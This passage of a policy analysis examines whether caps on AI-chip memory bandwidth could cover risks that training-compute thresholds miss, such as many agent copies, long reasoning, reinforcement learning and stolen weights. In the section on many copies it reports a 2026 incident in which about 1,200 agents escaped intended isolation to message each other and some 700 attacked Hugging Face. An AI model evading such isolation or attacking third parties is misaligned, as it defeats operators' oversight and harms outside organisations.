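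A memory cap would have to treat SRAM separately. An inspector at an HBM production line would never see a Groq 3, because Samsung makes it on a 4-nanometre line for logic chips. If the agreement simply added SRAM bandwidth to DRAM bandwidth, about 1,800 Groq racks would equal all the HBM bandwidth that Epoch AI counted worldwide. That would greatly overstate what the racks can do, since each has only 128 GB of SRAM. It makes more sense to count the chips themselves, as a compute cap would.

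### Graphics and phone memory

A count of HBM stacks would exclude GDDR and LPDDR. The December 2024 density test also excludes them, but the January 2026 limit on total DRAM bandwidth includes them. Huawei's 950PR, which probably uses memory similar to LPDDR, is the clearest example of a chip that a cap on HBM stacks would miss.

Replacing HBM this way takes more power and space. Ma and Patterson list an ordinary LPDDR5 module at 16 GB, 51 GB per second and 3 watts. Matching the H100's bandwidth would take 66 of them, drawing about 200 watts, while two HBM4 stacks would come close on 80 watts. But the 66 modules would hold more than a terabyte, so a developer could serve many more conversations from them if the processor had enough connections along its edge.

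A cap on HBM stacks would therefore make bandwidth more expensive without limiting the total. To limit it, the agreement would need to count all the DRAM attached to AI chips. Inspectors could count this memory at the packaging plant or server factory, where it meets the processor, and leave out phones and PCs.

### High-bandwidth flash

Flash is the memory in solid-state drives and phone storage. It keeps data without power and packs in far more bytes than DRAM, but it is slow to write and wears out. SanDisk, a flash maker, proposed stacking flash dies the way HBM makers stack DRAM dies, and SK Hynix later joined the project. Ma and Patterson expect one such stack to hold 512 GB, about ten times as much as an HBM4 stack, and to be read just as fast, at 1,638 GB per second.

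Flash is better suited to storing a model's weights than its KV cache. According to *SlipStream* (Saxena, Taneja and colleagues, 2026), flash that must last three years can sustain writes of about 1 GB per second, some two thousand times slower than HBM. The KV cache changes with every token, so it has to stay in HBM. The weights do not change while a model answers users, so a server can write them to flash once and read them for months.

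Flash also takes about 20 microseconds to respond, compared with 1 for HBM. In simulations of seven models, Saxena and colleagues found that a processor that fetched weights from flash only when it needed them ran about eleven times slower on average than it would with flash that had the same bandwidth but no delay. They then recorded the order in which the processor reads weights, which is the same on every pass, and fetched the weights ahead of time into a 40 MB buffer. This recovered 92% of the no-delay speed. Memory companies are still developing the stacks, so real products could fall short of these simulated results.

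If flash works as planned, it would loosen an HBM cap in the same way as SRAM but with far less silicon. One flash stack could hold Qwen3-32B's 64 GB of weights several times over, and the H100's HBM could then hold the caches for 40 conversations. It would take at least two stacks to read the weights as fast as the caches are read from HBM.

No memory threshold in the current US rules would cover flash stacks. A flash stack with the 11 by 11 millimetre footprint that Epoch AI gives for a standard HBM stack would have a bandwidth density of 13.5 GB per second per square millimetre. That is nearly seven times the December 2024 threshold of 2, but the threshold applies only to HBM and other DRAM. The January 2026 limit also counts only DRAM bandwidth, so a designer could add any number of flash stacks to a chip without raising the total. That would leave only the processor's TPP to control.

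Flash would also change which factories matter. YMTC already makes flash in volume, so China might be able to make flash stacks sooner than it can catch up in HBM.

### Processors near or under the memory

Engineers can also do the arithmetic in or near the memory. Ma and Patterson distinguish processing-in-memory, which puts small processors on the DRAM die, from processing-near-memory, which puts them on a separate die nearby. Processing-in-memory moves five to ten times as many bytes per watt as standard memory, but programmers must split a model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely need to exchange data. Ma and Patterson therefore prefer processing-near-memory for data centres, where the pieces can be up to a thousand times larger.

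One version puts the processor in the base die at the bottom of an HBM stack. It reads at the same speed as ordinary HBM but uses a third to a half as much power. A cap on stacks would work well for this design because inspectors at the memory plant would still count each one. A per-chip bandwidth limit would work poorly, because each stack becomes a small computer with about 2 terabytes per second of bandwidth, and a designer can use as many stacks as the job needs.

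US export rules might not cover such a stack. The eight-user decode example takes about 8 operations per byte, so a processor would need only about 16 trillion FLOP/s to keep up with an HBM4 stack. Its TPP would be about 260, a sixth of the lowest threshold. An exporter could also argue that the stack falls under the December 2024 exclusion for memory packaged with a processor, because the logic in the base die does more than control the memory.

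The more ambitious version replaces the HBM connection with a custom one that places DRAM directly on the processor, with many more links between them. This could give more bandwidth than HBM allows. Heat is the main obstacle because a stack has less surface to cool, though Ma and Patterson note that decode needs so little arithmetic that designers can run the processor slowly, which limits the heat. CXMT is reportedly interested in custom three-dimensional DRAM and may be pursuing a similar design. If one company makes the memory and bonds it to the processor, no separate stack changes hands, and inspectors can no longer compare the memory maker's records with the packaging plant's.

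### A definition that does not depend on DRAM

Drafters could avoid most of these gaps by, for instance, counting any memory outside the processor die, whatever its type, that a processor can read above a certain speed. That would cover HBM, flash stacks, custom DRAM and large banks of GDDR or LPDDR, but not ordinary solid-state drives. A typical flash card reads at about 4 GB per second, hundreds of times slower than a flash stack.

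The agreement would still need to decide how much to count memory that is fast to read but slow to write, since a terabyte per second of flash bandwidth can serve model weights but not caches. Counting flash at the full HBM rate would be simpler to verify and would remove the incentive to switch to it. This would cause little disruption if the drafters acted early, because no company would yet have a flash stack on the market to withdraw or redesign.

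## Risks that training-compute caps miss, and whether a memory limit reaches them

A memory cap would be hard to define and enforce, so it is worth having only if it addresses risks that training-compute caps miss. Those caps count only the operations used to train a model. They don't cover how many copies run afterwards, how long each copy reasons about a problem, or who has obtained the weights. Developers also have more and more ways to improve a model without adding much to its training compute.

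### Training compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the strongest case for keeping training compute as the measure. It proposes using the threshold only as an "initial filter". Developers whose models cross it would have to notify the regulator and test the models, and the test results would determine which safeguards are needed. The filter can be crude because the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold only has to do some testing and paperwork.

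Training compute suits this job because larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, which can do more harm. A developer can calculate the total before the run starts, in time to protect the weights from theft. A cloud company can check it from chip usage without seeing the model or the data. The total also tracks cost, which keeps small firms out of scope. A 2024 estimate put the cost of rented chips at about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶. And a developer using a given set of methods cannot cut the total without getting a weaker model.

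Training compute is a better filter than a model's abilities or its number of users, because nobody can test abilities before the model exists or count users before its release. The European Union's AI Act also lets the Commission classify a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as posing a systemic risk on other grounds, including its number of users.

The case for training-compute caps is weaker for improvements made after pre-training. Heim and Koessler estimated that these gave gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, and did not expect them to let a model skip several generations. They suggested that regulators could allow a margin of about ten times for future gains. They also advised counting only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning then usually added about 1% to the total. Both judgements predate reasoning models.

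### Many copies at once

A training cap puts no limit on how many copies of the finished model run at the same time. Memory bandwidth does, because every copy has to read its weights and its KV cache:

tokens per second ≤ total memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

In the earlier Qwen3-32B example, an H100 holds eight conversations, reads 10 GB per token and generates at most 335 tokens per second. One H100 therefore supports eight agents (models that work through a task in steps and use tools) if each agent has one conversation.

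Two cases from the summer of 2026 show this in practice. The smaller one is described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. In July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At eight per chip, 1,200 agents need 150 H100s. That is an upper figure for this model, since 1,200 is the total over several days and the agents did not all run at once.

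In the larger case, about 30,000 of Anthropic's own agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At eight agents per chip, they would need 3,750 H100s.

Neither company has published the size of the models involved, and frontier models probably need more. The next table shows how much the answer changes. Each row assumes the chips' memory is full, so every agent gets at most about 42 tokens per second. The Llama row uses the server size that Davies and colleagues calculated, eleven H100s for 32 users.

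| Model and set-up | Agents per H100 | H100s for 1,200 agents | H100s for 30,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 8,000 tokens each | 8 | 150 | 3,750 |
| Qwen3-32B, 28,000 tokens each | 2 | 600 | 15,000 |
| Llama 3 with 405 billion weights, 64,000 tokens each | about 3 | about 410 | about 10,300 |
| Qwen3-32B, 8,000 tokens each, weights and caches at four bits | 118 | 11 | 255 |

The longer contexts are probably more realistic for agents, since METR describes the transcripts it studied as extremely long. But an agent needs no bandwidth while it waits for a program to finish, so an operator could share chips among more agents than the table shows.

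No plausible national memory-bandwidth cap would have prevented the July incident. A country limited to 1% of the memory bandwidth that Epoch AI counted worldwide in March 2026 would still have the equivalent of about 210,000 H100s, enough for 1.7 million agents at eight per chip. The 1,200 agents would use less than a thousandth of that bandwidth, and Anthropic's 30,000 would use less than a fiftieth.

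A cap of that size would start to matter if a developer wanted to run millions of copies of a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies once training ends. At eight copies per chip, a million copies would need 125,000 H100s.

Memory also matters for the much smaller thresholds that trigger inspection, because a threshold based on TPP allows far more agents on some chips than on others. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow 16 H100s outside monitored sites, enough to run 128 agents, but 106 H20s with the same total TPP could run about 1,700, more than took part in July. Under the US rule on remote access, 757 H100s could run about 6,000 agents, while the same number of H200s could run nearly 29,000. Counting bandwidth and capacity would close much of this gap. This use of a memory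 measure is more modest than a national ceiling, but more practical.

### Longer reasoning

A reasoning model can give better answers if it writes more intermediate steps or makes many attempts and picks the best. The developer pays for this each time someone uses the model, so none of it appears in the training total. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for how much this is worth, where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

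effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference, the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, which Ord rounds to the level of a 10²⁷ model. The research behind the 0.7 suggests a range of 0.5 to 1, so the answer could be from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸. Even the bottom of that range is ten times the European threshold, although the model was trained with only a tenth of the threshold. Heim and Koessler's tenfold margin would not cover this gap.

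Ord points out limits to the rule. Most methods stop improving at some point, however much inference a developer adds, but OpenAI has shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much inference as the company's smallest reasoning model without levelling off. The gains are also largest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Worryingly, this includes hacking, because a computer can check whether a break-in worked.

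Whether a memory limit can restrict the use of repeated attempts at a question depends on how many people do it. If a model makes 10,000 attempts at a question that normally takes 500 tokens, it generates 5 million tokens, which takes one H100 about four hours with Qwen3-32B. No cap would stop a person from doing that once. But if a million users each asked one such question a day, the service would need about 173,000 H100s running around the clock.

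Ord expects that someone will first use a very large multiple of the usual inference on a few important tasks, and a memory limit is weakest against that use. The limit does create a trade-off at scale, because long reasoning and large numbers of copies draw on the same bandwidth. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Ord thinks the first systems as able as people could therefore cost more to run than human workers for a period, which would give governments time to study them. A memory cap would raise the cost of running them and so lengthen that period.

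Lawmakers could count inference toward the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) distinguishes the compute spent on each request from the compute spent on all requests together. The 5 million tokens above take about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a tiny fraction of any training threshold, while a total over all requests would mostly pick out popular services. Ord objects that any such rule would depend on how people use a model, whereas the present thresholds classify the model itself. A limit on installed memory avoids that problem because it depends on neither the model nor its use, but it also cannot single out the dangerous cases.

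### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Whether a training-compute cap covers reinforcement learning depends on its wording. A recital in the European Union's AI Act counts compute used before release for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. If regulators followed Heim and Koessler and counted only pre-training, they would leave out all three.

Even a complete count gives reinforcement learning little weight. Suppose a developer trains Qwen3-32B for 1,000 steps, with 8,000 attempts per step and 16,000 tokens per attempt. The model writes 128 billion tokens. At two operations per weight to write each token and six to learn from it, the run takes about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.3% of the European threshold. Yet writing those tokens would occupy 1,000 H100s for more than four days, at the 335 tokens per second in the example. (An attempt that grows to 16,000 tokens has an average length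 of 8,000, so that rate is about right.)

A memory limit adds most to a cap on training here, because generation takes much of the chip time in reinforcement learning and bandwidth sets how fast it runs. Halving the bandwidth would roughly double those four days. A cap on national totals would still leave room for many runs of this size, but it would slow the largest developers, who train bigger models on longer answers.

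Ord describes a more ambitious form of this training, which DeepMind used for its Go program AlphaGo Zero. In each search, the program used its network thousands of times to look many moves ahead and improve on the network's first guess. It then trained the network to predict what the search would choose, and used the improved network to guide the next round of search. After 40 days of repeating this cycle, the network played at about the level of a human professional without any search. Ord is unsure whether the same cycle would work for language models, because it could stall early or each round could take too long. If it worked, much of the computation would go into generating long chains of reasoning, which a memory limit would slow.

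Ord also worries that outsiders would not know it was happening, because he reads the AI Act as requiring oversight only once a developer deploys a model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites later legal work which concludes instead that the Act covers systems a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions, but finds that nobody has worked out how those duties apply to inference.

### Smaller and more efficient models

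The compute needed for a given ability falls every year. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model at the level of GPT-4 has been falling about fourfold a year because of better algorithms and cheaper chips. Heim and Koessler put the doubling time for operations per dollar at 2.1 years, or growth of 1.4 times a year, so better algorithms account for the remaining factor of nearly three. At that rate, an ability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take less than 10²⁵ after a little over two years.

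Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress that regulators can handle by updating the threshold. Deliberate avoidance is harder to deal with. A developer can distil a large model by training a small one on its answers. It can also fine-tune or reuse parts of existing models, or expand a small trained model into a larger one instead of training from scratch.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* estimates that expansion saves 20 to 76% of the compute, and suggests halving the threshold for developers who use it, to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the European Union. The lower threshold would catch many of these developers but miss those who save more than half. A developer who saved 76% could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model with only 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

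A memory limit hardly helps with any of this, and it restricts less as models become more efficient. A model with 8 billion weights and 32 layers takes 16 GB at two bytes per weight, and each agent's 8,000-token cache takes about 1 GB. An H100 can hold about 61 agents running this model, compared with eight running a 32-billion-weight model. If a distilled 8-billion-weight model became as good as today's 32-billion-weight model, the same memory cap would allow more than seven times as many agents of that quality.

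A large model must first generate the examples used to train a small one, and memory bandwidth limits that step. But a developer who collects those examples through another company's public service uses none of its own memory bandwidth to generate them.

### Stolen and openly released weights

A training cap applies to whoever trains the model, but someone who steals the weights or downloads published ones uses no training compute. Ansari calls the spread of capable models onto consumer hardware a gap in controls that depend on large providers. Fine-tuning makes this worse because it can remove a model's safeguards.

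A single server can run even a very large stolen model. DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public, has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 GB at one byte each. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB of memory. By the cache size that Zhao and colleagues report, the remaining 457 GB can hold about 800 conversations of 8,000 tokens at once, or about 65 of 100,000. No national memory cap could stop a thief from getting one server, and a limit on each chip's bandwidth would only slow the server down.

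Memory still limits how widely the thief can use the model. Ord argues that stolen and open weights become less valuable as more of a model's ability comes from inference, because the new owner has to pay for that inference. Running a model as widely as its developer does would cost far more than training it. A memory cap strengthens this effect by making the necessary chips scarcer. It offers some protection against a rival state or company that copies a model to deploy it widely, but almost none against a small group that wants a single copy for an attack.

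### The cost to ordinary services

A memory cap restricts an agent booking flights as much as one breaking into a server if both read the same number of bytes per token. A binding cap would therefore make every service slower or more expensive, and most of the output it removed would be harmless. The loss would be large because, according to Ord, serving a commercial frontier model usually takes more compute over the model's life than training it.

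The output of safety work would fall too. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every action Anthropic's agents take on that internal platform before it happens, and that more than a billion decisions went through the monitor in August. It blocked about one in 47,000. If such monitors are language models, they need memory bandwidth as well.

Hardware signals are of little use to regulators who want to exempt harmless work. Ansari describes classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, using measurements such as power draw, network traffic and memory bandwidth. Researchers have not systematically tested these classifiers against operators who try to disguise their work. A harmful agent and a chatbot both run decode, so they would probably produce similar measurements.

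It would be better to use memory as Heim and Koessler use training FLOP, to decide who needs closer attention. Operators above a certain installed bandwidth would have to identify their customers, log what their agents do and report incidents, but nobody would have to switch off a chip. President Biden's 2023 order took a step toward this by requiring cloud companies to report clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second with fast networking. That is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, enough for 800,000 agents at eight per chip, so a threshold aimed at agents would have to be much lower. Bandwidth is as easy to calculate as training compute and is known as soon as the chips are installed, but it is a much poorer sign of danger because the largest sites will often be the ones serving ordinary customers.

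A threshold on each site would also give operators a reason to spread their chips out. Ord notes that inference needs large single data centres much less than pre-training does. Somala adds that many of China's advertised clusters of 10,000 GPUs are scattered groups of chips, which are poorly suited to training a frontier model but can serve one. The 3,750 H100s for 30,000 agents would draw less than 4 megawatts, well under the roughly 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably detect a site. Regulators would have to add up each operator's chips across all its sites, which requires good records of who owns them.

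### Software that needs less memory

The formula also shows how software weakens a memory cap. Halving the bytes read per token doubles the output that a fixed cap allows, with no new hardware to inspect. In the table of agents above, compressing the weights and caches to four bits cuts the chips needed for 30,000 agents from 3,750 to 255.

Somala concludes that a country with one-fifteenth of a rival's hardware could still run twice as much inference if its software were 30 times as efficient. The 30 comes from a comparison that found DeepSeek's R1 about 27 times cheaper to run than OpenAI's o1. That comparison probably reflects the prices the two companies charged, which include profit margins, so the efficiency gap was likely smaller. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes more broadly from DeepSeek's example that developers short of hardware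 will find ways around any single point of control.

These gains matter less in a contest between countries than for an absolute limit. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies can use them too, and a country with a tenth of the bandwidth would still have roughly a tenth of the output. But if a treaty were meant to keep the world's agents below some number, its drafters would have to lower the bandwidth cap as software improved. If the bytes per token halved every year, the cap would have to halve every year as well.

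A limit on arithmetic alongside the memory limit would stop part of the erosion. Generating a token with Qwen3-32B takes about 80 billion operations, including attention. At its 16-bit peak, an H100 could never generate more than about 12,400 tokens per second, however little memory each one needed. That is 37 times the 335 tokens per second in the example, so software could still raise its speed a great deal. An H20 has far less arithmetic capacity, and its ceiling of about 1,850 tokens per second is less than three times what it can already do with full memory. The two-part US test of January 2026 has this advantage over a memory limit alone, but its thresholds are so high that software could still raise speeds a lot. A smaller model also gets around both limits, since it needs fewer operations and fewer bytes.

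Chatham House recommends combining thresholds on training compute, limits on who may run which queries and at what scale, and identity checks by cloud companies. Many of the tools for limiting queries already exist. Ansari rated twenty ways to govern inference and found that fifteen had commercial technology behind them. A second rater gave the same rating in five of the seven cases they compared. But Ansari found none of the twenty adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, because most rely on the company operating the service to cooperate.

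A memory limit is most useful against that kind of adversary, because inspectors can count memory at the factory whether or not the eventual operator cooperates. For a company's customers, or for agents like those in the July incident, the operator's own monitoring and isolation are cheaper and more precise.

The final table assumes a limit on a country's total installed memory bandwidth that also covers memory other than HBM.

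| Risk | Covered by a cap on training FLOP? | Reached by a memory limit? | Main weakness of the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many copies working at once | No | Yes for millions of agents, no for thousands | 1,200 agents need only about 150 H100s in the basic example |
| Longer reasoning at run time | No | Partly, if many people use it | One very long answer takes a single chip a few hours |
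| Reinforcement learning after pre-training | Partly, depending on the wording | Yes, it slows the largest runs | Small runs fit easily under a national cap |
| Distilled or more efficient models | No, if they fall below the threshold | Hardly | Smaller models let more agents run on the same memory |
| Stolen or openly released weights | No | Only for large-scale use | One server can run a very large model |
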